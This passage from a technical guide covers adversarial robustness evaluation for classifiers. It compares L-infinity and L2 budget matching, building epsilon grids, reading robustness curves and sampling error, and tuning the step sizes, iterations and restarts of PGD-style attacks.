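Under an L-infinity limit, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The best attack moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so feature i lowers it by ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible drop in the margin is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = Σ|wᵢ| is the L1 norm.

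Under an L2 limit, the features share one budget. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ is parallel to w. The best attack therefore perturbs each feature in proportion to its weight, and the largest drop is ε‖w‖₂.

The attack succeeds once the drop reaches m, which gives the exact minimum distances:

- L-infinity distance = m / ‖w‖₁
- L2 distance = m / ‖w‖₂

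These formulas ignore range limits. A feature already at its maximum can't move further up, so the true distance may be longer.

For a single linear model with weight vector w, an input's L2 distance to the decision boundary is always ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times its L-infinity distance. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that the model's two robustness curves are therefore the same curve with the ε axis stretched by that factor, so an evaluator can measure one and calculate the other.

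But the factor depends on the model. Suppose model A gives four features a weight of 1 each and has a margin of 1 on some applicant. Model B gives one feature a weight of 2, ignores the rest, and has a margin of 0.8.

| Model | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model B is more robust for this applicant under L-infinity, and model A is more robust under L2. The correct conversion factor is 2 for A and 1 for B, so no single factor works for both models.

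Much the same holds for non-linear models when perturbations are small, with the gradient in place of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an attack raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's L1 norm under L-infinity, and ε times its L2 norm under L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) use this approximation in an attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, dividing the margin by the appropriate gradient norm to get a first estimate of the distance to the boundary.

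For a non-linear model the factor also varies from row to row, so stretching the axis no longer turns one curve into the other. Göpfert and colleagues give an example in which the decision boundary is a parabola and every point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve therefore changes in a single step. The points' L-infinity distances vary, so the L-infinity curve changes in several steps.

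### Five candidate radii

People have proposed several L2 radii to match a given L-infinity budget ε. For d = 30 and ε = 0.1, these radii differ by a factor of more than five.

| Rule | Multiple of the L-infinity ε | L2 radius | What the two budgets have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inscribed ball | 1 | 0.100 | Largest change to any one feature |
| Equal volume | (2/√π) × Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) | 0.286 | Amount of input space |
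| Uniform noise | √(d/3) | 0.316 | Root-mean-square length of noise that fills the box |
| Equal first-order effect | √(2d/π) | 0.437 | Damage to a model with a Gaussian gradient |
| Enclosing ball | √d | 0.548 | Length of the longest perturbation |

Matching budgets by the inscribed or enclosing ball determines in advance which norm will look more damaging. At a radius of 0.100, the L-infinity attacker does at least as well as the L2 attacker, and at 0.548 the reverse is true. Neither radius is therefore suitable for testing which kind of attack hurts a model more.

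**Equal volume.** Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial (for d = 30, Γ(16) is 15!). *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) uses the equal-volume rule to compare attacks "of similar strength", pairing an L-infinity ε of 0.03 with an L2 ε of 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

Other researchers use a shortcut, √(d/π) × ε, which comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) and is reused in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). It gives 0.309 in the worked case, 8% above the exact radius, and the excess approaches 17% as d grows. The 2018 paper also uses the wrong d for CIFAR-10. It converts an L-infinity ε of 2/255 to an L2 radius of 36/255, the formula's result for d = 1,024, which is the number of pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so d should be 3,072, which gives about 63/255. Counting the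 time steps of a three-channel sensor but not the channels would be the same mistake.

Treating equal volumes as equal strength assumes that adversarial examples are spread evenly through the allowed region, which they are not. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports that none of the adversarial examples its L1 attacks found lay inside the L-infinity ball, although that ball contained most of the L1 ball's volume. Equal-volume balls also cover different perturbations. Araujo and colleagues prove that the overlap between two such balls shrinks toward zero as d grows, and it is already down to about 13% at d = 30.

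**Uniform noise.** If each of d features independently receives uniform noise between −ε and ε, its mean squared change is ε²/3, so the root-mean-square L2 length of the noise is ε√(d/3). This conversion suits a sensor with a separate noise limit for each feature, but only for studying random disturbances, because attacks push most features close to their limits.

The linear derivation suggests setting the L2 ε to ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times the L-infinity ε, where g is the gradient, so that both attacks reduce the margin equally to first order. If the components of g look like independent Gaussian draws, this ratio is close to √(2d/π). *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) derives a related result for the distance to a randomly chosen plane. As printed, its ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance tends to √(2/π), about 0.80, which can't be right because the L2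 distance is never smaller than the L-infinity distance. The proof omits a factor of √d, and restoring it gives an average ratio of 4.41 for d = 30, close to the 4.37 given by √(2d/π).

Measuring the ratio takes only one gradient evaluation per row, so there is no need to assume a Gaussian gradient. If a model relies equally on five of the 30 features and ignores the others, the ratio is √5 and the matched radius is 0.224, compared with 0.437 under the Gaussian assumption. For tabular models that depend on a few strong features, the matched radius could be well below the Gaussian value.

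**Enclosing ball.** Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale ε this way because it keeps the typical change per pixel and the average signal-to-noise ratio constant. This scaling also comes closest to the L2 length of the perturbations that L-infinity attacks produce. When Araujo and colleagues ran L-infinity PGD with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.40 on an undefended model and 1.64 on one trained against L2 attacks. The enclosing ball's radius, which is the maximum possible length, was about 1.72, while an equal-volume ball would have a radius of 0.83.

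### Whether to match at all

Many comparisons don't need a match. Araujo and colleagues tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under equal-volume budgets:

| Training | Robust accuracy under L-infinity PGD | Robust accuracy under L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | 43% | 37% |
| Against L2 attacks | 37% | 52% |

Each column compares two models under the same attack with the same ε. The L-infinity-trained model does better in the first column and the L2-trained model in the second, and neither result depends on how the two budgets relate. Comparisons across a row do depend on how the budgets relate. The L-infinity-trained model seems weaker under L2 attacks (37%) than under L-infinity attacks (43%), but a small enough L2 radius would reverse the order.

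Some questions are about the rows, though, such as whether training against one norm also protects against the other, or which norm exposes more weaknesses in a deployed system. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, argue that answering such questions requires ε ranges of comparable strength. To show this, they cut their own ranges unevenly, and two of their five attack types then looked stronger than in the full results.

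Kang and colleagues match budgets by outcome instead of geometry. At the bottom of each range, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary model on clean data. At the top, the attack should greatly reduce accuracy or confuse a human. On large photographs, they used L-infinity values from 1 to 32 brightness levels and L2 values from 150 to 4,800. The L2 values are 150 times the L-infinity values, whereas the ratio would be 188 if the two balls had equal volume and 388 if the L2 ball just enclosed the L-infinity ball. They accept only conclusions that would hold if ε were scaled differently within the ranges.

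*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by much the same team, makes the calibration numerical. It measures the best accuracy that adversarial training achieves at each ε. For each type of attack, it then picks the six values of ε whose accuracies come closest to those for L-infinity. This gives "comparable" a definite meaning, but the match depends on the reference architecture and requires training models at every ε. That training might take an afternoon for a small tabular dataset, but it is probably impractical for a large speech model.

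Geometric matching can turn a sensible L-infinity budget into an impossible L2 budget. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between inputs of different classes in several datasets, including a smartphone motion-sensor dataset with 561 features and six activities. With that dataset's features scaled to between 0 and 1, the smallest distance was 0.26 in L-infinity and 1.26 in L2. As the previous section explained, no model can be robust on two inputs of different classes that lie less than 2ε apart. An L-infinity ε of 0.1 avoids this problem for every pair they measured, but the equal-volume L2 radius is 1.15, nearly twice the 0.63 at which the problem begins. At that radius, a model could fail the L2 test simply because some of the activities resemble each other.

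Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set a separate budget for each norm. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they used 0.3 for L-infinity and 2 for L2. An L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball would have a radius of about 4.1. In the sample that Risse and colleagues measured, the closest digits of different classes were 3.03 apart, so an attack with a budget of 4.1 could turn one genuine digit into another.

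Even when budgets are well matched, a difference in results between norms may come from the attacks rather than the model. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model against L-infinity, L1 and L2 gradient attacks together. It appeared to resist the L1 and L2 attacks, but mostly because of gradient masking, and attacks that used no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. An attack's slack, as described in the first section, can differ between norms on the same model.

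Reporting a separate curve for each norm, with ε justified in that norm's units, is the better default. Readers can then compare models under each norm and apply a matching rule later. Reporting only one norm is riskier, and Simonetto and colleagues list their use of L2 alone among their benchmark's limitations. If a real attacker could use either kind of perturbation, the evaluator should also report the share of rows on which both kinds of attack fail.

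If a study does need matched budgets, matching them by distances on a reference model seems better than matching them by volume. The evaluator finds the ε in each norm at which the attack makes the reference model misclassify half of the rows it originally got right, and treats those two values as equivalent. The evaluator has to assume that the reference model is typical, so it shouldn't be one of the models under comparison. These distances are also the basis for the ε grid.

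### Building the grid

A fixed-budget attack needs a list of ε values to run at. If the smallest value already breaks every model, or the largest breaks none, the results don't show how robustness changes with ε, and the models all look alike.

The remedy is a pilot run that applies a minimum-norm attack to every model, once per norm, on a few hundred rows from outside the test set. Pintor and colleagues propose an attack that works under both L-infinity and L2. Rows that the model gets wrong without any attack have a distance of zero, so the evaluator leaves them out and looks at the quantiles of the remaining distances. The pilot uses separate rows because an evaluator who has seen the test results can choose, perhaps without noticing, the values of ε that favour one model.

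Suppose that three models of a 30-feature table give these pooled distances (the numbers are invented):

| Norm | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| L2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

Doubling from just below the 5th percentile gives an L-infinity grid of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. For L2 it gives 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 1.28 and 2.56. Both grids should also include zero to measure clean accuracy.

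Seven evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 0.64 would waste most of the points, because the second value, 0.115, is already past the median distance. The geometric spacing need not be exact, so it makes sense to add 0.06 to the L-infinity grid, where the curve is probably falling fastest, and any ε the evaluator has justified from sensor noise or attacker cost. The headline result should use that justified value, and the rest of the grid shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

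The grid should extend until robust accuracy reaches zero. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any row into one that the model assigns to another class, so if robust accuracy never reaches zero, the attack is failing. Tables can be an exception, because true robust accuracy can level off above zero if the model relies heavily on features that the attacker may not change. An evaluator can check for this by taking a row that survived the attack, keeping its fixed features, and copying in the changeable features of rows from another class. If any copy changes the prediction, the attack missed an error at that budget. If none does, robust accuracy may really level off above zero.

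Every model needs the same ε grid within a norm. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) instead chooses the L-infinity ε for each model so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. This works well for comparing attacks, the paper's purpose, because an attack's advantage is easiest to see when the model still gets about half of the inputs right. Using this method to compare models would give every model about the same score.

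For tabular data, ε can also be chosen without attacking any of the models. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) link two rows when their labels differ and their allowed regions overlap. No model can be robust on both linked rows. They then find the largest set of links in which no row appears twice. If that set has 80 links in a dataset of 1,000 rows, any model must fail on at least 80 rows, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 92%. Vos and Verwer compute this bound over a range of ε and choose the values at which the bound is at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range. Nobody can tilt this grid toward a favoured model. However, its values may be well above the distances at which ordinary neural networks fail, so it works better as a supplement to the pilot than as a replacement.

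### Crossing curves and the area beneath them

The curves often cross. Risse and colleagues compared five ways of training the same small network on CIFAR-10. The first three columns below restate their L-infinity results as robust accuracy, and the last gives the average height of the curve between the smallest and largest ε.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
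| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% | 32% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% | 41% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% | 36% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% | 25% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, so a paper that tested only one of these budgets could have reached either conclusion, depending on which it chose. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 used a single ε. The 2026 re-ranking by Scionis and colleagues, described in the first section, found that the rankings of newer models also change with ε.

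The order of two models at one ε need not hold at another. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists that share no ε values, there are a dataset and two models such that one model is more robust at every value on the first list and the other is more robust at every value on the second. Crossings can also differ between norms, even for linear models. In one of their examples, two such models have L2 robustness curves that cross and L-infinity curves that don't.

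A curve can also reveal that a model's robustness extends little beyond the ε used in training. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues saw a change of slope near the training ε, which suggests that training had pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance. Measuring only at the training ε would favor such a model, so evaluators should include at least one larger value.

The area under the curve condenses all this into one number. With a grid, the trapezoid rule is enough. It multiplies the average accuracy of each pair of neighbouring points by the gap in ε between them, then adds up the results. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) computes its robustness score this way over a stated interval. For adversarial training in the table, the area from 1/255 to 8/255 is 3 × 47% + 4 × 20%, or 221 in units of percentage points times 1/255.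 Dividing by the width of 7 gives an average accuracy of 32%.

If the curve reaches zero, the full area under it equals the average minimum distance over all test rows, with rows the model already gets wrong counted as zero. A few very distant rows can therefore dominate the area. If 95 of 100 rows have a distance of 0.05 and five have a distance of 1.0, those five contribute more than half of it. Stopping the integral at a fixed ε limits this, because no row can then count for more than that ε. The upper limit must be the same for every model, and the report should state it. A logarithmic ε axis is fine for reading the curve, but the area on such a plot is a different quantity that gives small budgets far more weight.

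Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from different models are not directly comparable, because the models have different clean accuracies (their benchmark normalises for this when it scores attacks). A model can gain area by being more accurate on clean data, by being more robust, or both. It helps to publish clean accuracy next to the area, and to compare average distances over only the rows that both models classify correctly without an attack. Neither removes the main objection to the area, which is that it hides where the models' curves cross. In the table, the robust-loss model scores almost ten points higher than adversarial training on average, but five points lower at 1/255.

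### Checking that the curve never rises

Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.04 is also allowed at ε = 0.08, so a model's true robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. If measured accuracy rises from 51% at 0.04 to 54% at 0.08, the attack at 0.08 has missed adversarial examples that the attack at 0.04 found.

This check takes no extra work and catches several common faults. The step size may suit one ε and not another, or the random starting points may have been unlucky. Cinà and colleagues also point out that many attack implementations return the last perturbation they tried, even if an earlier one was better. An attack can find an adversarial example at step 30, move away from it, and report failure at step 40.

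If robust accuracy rises with ε, the curve can be repaired by recording the smallest ε at which any attack succeeded on each row and counting that row as broken at every larger ε. It helps to check the raw curve first, because the repair hides any rise. If attacks at the larger budget missed examples that were found at the smaller one, they may well have missed others that were found at neither, and the search settings need attention. A raw curve that never rises may still be too high, because an attack can fail consistently at every ε.

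### Sampling error

A finite test set gives only an estimate of robust accuracy on new data. If p is the robust accuracy and n the number of test rows, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* uses the same expression for the share of points that lie within ε of the boundary, and notes that it does not depend on the number of features. It is largest when p is 50%:

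| Test rows | Standard error at 50% | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 4.7 points | 41% to 59% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |

Image researchers usually have thousands of test images, but many tabular datasets leave only about a hundred rows for testing. With 114 rows, two models that score 48% and 55% may well be equally robust.

Testing both models on the same rows makes the comparison more precise, because only the rows on which they differ show which is more robust. Suppose model A withstands the attack on 12 rows where B fails, and B withstands it on four where A fails. The difference is 8 rows out of 114, or 7.0 percentage points. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 6.6 if each model had been tested on its own random sample. Even so, two equally robust models would produce a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 4, in either direction, about 8%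 of the time by chance.

Sampling error can't explain a rising curve if every ε uses the same rows, because the rule then holds for each row separately. If even one row fails at 0.04 and survives at 0.08, the attack missed an adversarial example at 0.08. A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the attack was strong, since adding test rows doesn't correct a weak search.

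## FGSM, BIM and PGD: step size, iterations and restarts

The table gives the exact updates for FGSM, BIM and PGD, where g is the gradient of the loss at the current input, α is the step size and T is the number of steps.

| Attack | Starting perturbation | L-infinity step | L2 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Zero | ε × sign(g), once | ε × g/‖g‖₂, once |
| BIM | Zero | α × sign(g), T times | α × g/‖g‖₂, T times |
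| PGD | Random point within ε | α × sign(g), T times | α × g/‖g‖₂, T times |

The sign function replaces each positive component with 1 and each negative one with −1. For a gradient g = (3, −4) and step size α = 0.1, the L-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1) and the L2 step is (0.06, −0.08).

After every step, BIM and PGD project δ back into the allowed region. Under L-infinity, they clip each δᵢ to between −ε and ε. Under L2, they multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε. They then clip the perturbed row to its valid ranges. If the original row was valid, this second clipping cannot lengthen δ, so δ stays within the ε limit.

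An L2 attack should set the gradient to zero for features the attacker cannot change before it divides the gradient by its length. If it does so afterwards, and those features account for 99% of the gradient's squared length, each step will have only a tenth of its intended length.

### Why the attacks normalise the gradient

General descriptions of PGD often write the step as α × g, without taking the sign of the gradient g or dividing it by its norm. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) writes it this way, as do Croce and Hein. Taken literally, this formula makes the step length depend on the model as well as on α.

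Suppose model B is a copy of a two-class model A with all its logits multiplied by 10. The two models give every input the same label, so they are equally robust. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the gradient's length is proportional to the probability that the model gives the wrong class. If the correct class leads by 2 logits under A, that probability is about 0.12. Under B the lead is 20, and the probability is about two in a billion. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies the gradient by 10, but B's gradient is still almost six million times shorter than A's. If the attack's step is proportional to the unnormalized gradient, a step size that works well on A would barely move the input on B, and B would look far more robust.

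Taking the sign of the gradient or dividing the gradient by its length removes differences in magnitude. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD standard, uses sign steps because they make the step size simpler to set.

Normalising the gradient can't help if the computer rounds it to exactly zero. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD left 90.2% robust accuracy at an L-infinity ε of 8/255, with a step size of either ε/10 or ε/2. Dividing the logits by a million doesn't change the predicted labels, but it reduced robust accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. Counting the rows with zero gradient before the attack starts can quickly reveal this problem.

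### What FGSM can and cannot show

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives FGSM by treating the loss as linear near the input, which gives the same L-infinity attack as for the linear model in the previous section. FGSM is exact for logistic regression. It raised the error rate of a logistic regression model classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

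If FGSM fails on a non-linear model, this shows only that the model is right at one point in the ball. The model may still fail partway to that point or in another direction. Trying a few shorter steps in the same direction can reveal the first kind of failure and needs only forward passes.

FGSM is particularly misleading for models trained to resist it. Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way with a large ε overfit to FGSM's examples and had no robustness to PGD. Even on the networks they trained with PGD, FGSM gave higher robust accuracy than their strongest PGD attack, at 95.6% versus 89.3% on MNIST and 56.1% versus 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

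FGSM is still a useful check on the iterative attacks, which should do at least as well. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested both FGSM and BIM on an ImageNet classifier. BIM did more damage while ε was below 48 brightness levels but then stopped improving, whereas FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero at 128. BIM was allowed the same perturbations as FGSM at 128, so it had missed errors that a single step could find. Counting a row as broken if either attack breaks it avoids this problem and adds one gradient evaluation per row.

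### How far the steps can reach

A sign step moves each feature by α, so T steps move it by at most αT. BIM starts from the clean input, which is ε from the edge of the allowed range, so it needs αT ≥ ε to reach that edge. PGD starts each feature at a random offset between −ε and ε from its clean value. A feature that starts at −ε may need to finish at +ε, so PGD needs αT ≥ 2ε.

*TabAttackBench* sets α = ε/T, so the steps add up to ε. This is just enough for BIM to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation, but PGD falls short. For a linear model with 30 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and an L-infinity ε of 0.1, the largest possible drop in the margin is ε‖w‖₁, or 0.3, as the previous section showed. With ten steps of 0.01, BIM moves every feature to the edge and achieves the full 0.3.

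PGD does worse. On average, half of the features start on the harmful side of their original value, so they reach the edge and stop there. The others start on the wrong side, somewhere between −ε and 0. After moving by ε they finish between 0 and ε, at ε/2 on average. The mean harmful change is therefore:

½ × ε + ½ × ε/2 = 0.75ε

A single PGD run lowers the margin by only 0.225 on average. Suppose an applicant has a margin of 0.25. FGSM and BIM both change the decision, but a single run of PGD, nominally a stronger attack than FGSM, succeeds only about 7% of the time. Twenty restarts raise this to almost 80% but take 200 times as much compute as FGSM.

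Much the same happens under L2. With many features, a random point in the L2 ball lies near the surface and almost at right angles to the weight vector. Each step turns the perturbation toward the weight vector, and the projection then shortens it to fit within the ball. Ten equal steps achieve about 75% of the full margin drop if they total ε, about 96% if they total 2ε and about 98% if they total 2.5ε. No total achieves the full drop, because each step turns the perturbation less as it approaches the best direction.

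Adding iterations doesn't solve the problem if α shrinks in proportion. Under L-infinity, a thousand steps of ε/1000 also achieve 75% on average. An evaluator who doubles T and recalculates α = ε/T sees no change in robust accuracy and may conclude that the attack has converged. In a convergence check, α has to stay fixed while T grows.

### The published settings compared

For a PGD attack on a linear model under L-infinity, let r = αT/ε, where α is the step size, T is the number of iterations and ε is the perturbation radius. Averaged over uniform random starts, the attack achieves a fraction 1 − (2 − r)²/4 of the largest possible margin drop when r is between 0 and 2, and all of it when r is above 2. Published settings can therefore be compared by their values of r.

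The original BIM used a step of one brightness level and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. Kurakin and colleagues chose that number to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts. The "linear share" in the table is the share of the full margin drop on a linear model.

| Settings | Start | α | T | αT/ε | Linear share |
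|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 8 levels | Clean | ε/8 | 10 | 1.25 | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Random | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | Random | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75 | 98% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 hardest test | Random | ε/4 | 20 | 5 | 100% |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | Random | ε/4 | 20 | 5 | 100% |
| α = ε/T | Random | ε/T | Any | 1 | 75% |
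| α = 2.5ε/T | Random | 2.5ε/T | Any | 2.5 | 100% |

The MNIST setting of 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 can't cross the ball, because the steps total at most 0.4 per coordinate and the ball is 0.6 wide. When Mądry and colleagues increased the number of steps from 40 to 100, robust accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.8%, perhaps partly because 100 steps of 0.01 can cross it.

Steps that cover enough distance on a linear model may not do so on a curved one, where the gradient changes direction along the way and some steps undo others. The common rule α = 2.5ε/T limits the total distance to 2.5ε, only slightly more than the ball's diameter of 2ε. It gives a step size of ε/4 at T = 10 and ε/40 at T = 100, which may be too small for a model with an irregular loss. Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε and choosing T separately keeps the step size from shrinking as T grows.

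### Steps that are too large

A large step covers the distance quickly but can keep overshooting the best perturbation. Suppose the most harmful change to a sensor reading is +0.03, with ε = 0.1. Starting from the clean reading, BIM with α = 0.1 jumps to +0.1, where the gradient points back. The next step returns to zero, and the attack alternates between these two values however many iterations it runs. With α = 0.01, it gets to within about 0.01 of the target. When α is at least 2ε, each sign step sends every feature with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack tests little besides the corners of the box.

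A single fixed α also can't suit every ε in a sweep. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tested step sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 with ten iterations and measured success as the percentage fall in ROC AUC. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the smallest step was best, at 64.8% against 57.6% and 40.1% for the larger ones. At 16/255, the middle step was best, at 78.7%. At 32/255, the two larger steps were nearly tied, at 86.8% and 87.5%.

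Starting from a clean input, ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.1, which is too short to reach the edge of the ball at ε = 32/255 (about 0.125). At ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a single step of 0.05 is larger than ε. Eddoubi and colleagues built each perturbation on other detectors before testing it on the target, so their best values may not be the best for attacking a model directly. The dependence on ε should hold for direct attacks too, since it follows from the distances involved.

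A fixed step size can cause problems at both ends of the L-infinity grid from the previous section, which runs from 0.01 to 0.64. Suppose PGD takes 40 steps of 0.01. At ε = 0.01, each step is half the width of the allowed range, and the attack may oscillate. At ε = 0.64, the steps total only 0.4, and the attack on a linear model achieves 53% of the full margin drop on average, as if ε were about 0.34. The accuracy curve therefore flattens at large ε, making the model look more robust there than it is. The check that robust accuracy never rises with ε would probably miss this, because accuracy still falls, but too slowly. Setting the step size α to a fraction of ε removes the problem at both ends.

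*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports a search over step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on several image models, with 150 iterations. The best on average was ε/10 for L-infinity and ε/4 for L2. These are reasonable starting points, but on the model with rescaled logits described earlier, ε/2 beat ε/10 by more than ten percentage points.

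Another option is to start with large steps and shrink them. AutoAttack's version of PGD, APGD, does this automatically, as a later section explains. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) uses APGD's schedule, which starts at 2ε and halves the step at set checkpoints if progress has been poor. In a decaying schedule written by hand, the steps must add up to at least 2ε for the attack to be able to cross the ball. If α halves at every iteration, the total is less than twice the first step, so the first step must be larger than ε.

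*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws the step size at random instead, and reports better results than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST for the same computation. This is attractive when nobody knows a good α in advance, although the steps must still cover enough total distance.

### How many iterations

Advice on the number of iterations, T, used to be based on the observation that the loss levels off quickly. Mądry and colleagues saw this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that the loss stopped rising before the attack's 20th and last step. The evidence below shows that the loss may not level off quickly on a new model.

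In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into features for a simple classifier. They ran L2 PGD with 10 steps and with 200, using five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10. They also ran the one-step attack, and kept the most damaging result for each image.

The ViT-B/16 encoder still got 60.1% of its originally correct images right after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2.0 points over the same interval, while 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20. The rank correlation between an encoder's score at 10 steps and its later loss was −0.006, so the 10-step score gave no indication of how much an encoder would lose by 200 steps.

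Insufficient reach can't be the whole explanation. At T = 10, the rule α = ε/T gives steps of ε/10, but α = 2.5ε/T gives steps of ε/4, which can cross the ball. An automatic step size didn't solve the problem either. When Huang and colleagues used APGD, the encoder DeiT3 ViT-B/16 led EfficientNet-B0 by 74.0% to 60.7% after 10 steps but trailed it by 55.7% to 58.0% after 100, so an evaluator with only the 10-step results would have picked the wrong model. The problem also appeared under L-infinity, where ViT-B/16 lost 27.7 points between 10 and 100 steps.

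Even 200 steps weren't quite enough for ViT-B/16, whose score fell from 8.2% to 5.9% in a further run with 500. The encoders' ranking by how much they lost hardly changed, though.

The longer test took 41.03 GPU-hours and the short one 2.15, so an evaluator with many models may not be able to run the longer test on all of them. Huang and colleagues found that a ratio they call drift is a better guide than the short test's score to which models need the longer test. For each input, they measure how much further 10-step PGD lowers the margin than the one-step attack does, and divide that by the drop a linear model would predict. The predicted drop is ε‖g‖₂ under L2 and ε‖g‖₁ under L-infinity, where g is now the gradient of the margin. Drift is zero on a linear model because the first step is already the best one.

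An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss. If the evaluator could run the longer test on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, compared with five if the evaluator chose those with the highest scores on the short test.

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 did not lower the accuracy of four adversarially trained encoders, but ε was small for them, so this doesn't show that short attacks are reliable for evaluating such models. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the first section, for example, did much worse under a longer attack with larger steps and more restarts.

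### What restarts add

A restart repeats PGD from a new random point, and a row counts as robust only if no run breaks it. If one run breaks a given row with probability q, at least one of R independent runs breaks it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. For q = 5%, 20 runs succeed 64% of the time. Restarts don't help if q is zero. BIM always starts from the clean input, so repeating it on a deterministic model gives the same result.

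Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from each dataset and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This suggests that a few restarts are enough, at least on networks like theirs, but the benefit depends on ε. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, 100 runs lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST model from 91.3% to 87.6% at ε = 0.3, the value used in its training, and from 32.1% to 13.8% at ε = 0.35.

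Longer runs and extra restarts also draw on the same computing budget. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 91.8% after one run of 100 steps and 90.4% after twenty runs of 40 steps, which needed eight times as many gradient evaluations. Twenty runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. It seems sensible to make single runs long enough before adding restarts, and to start one run from the clean input, as Huang and colleagues do. On a nearly linear model, that run avoids the 75% problem without extra computation.

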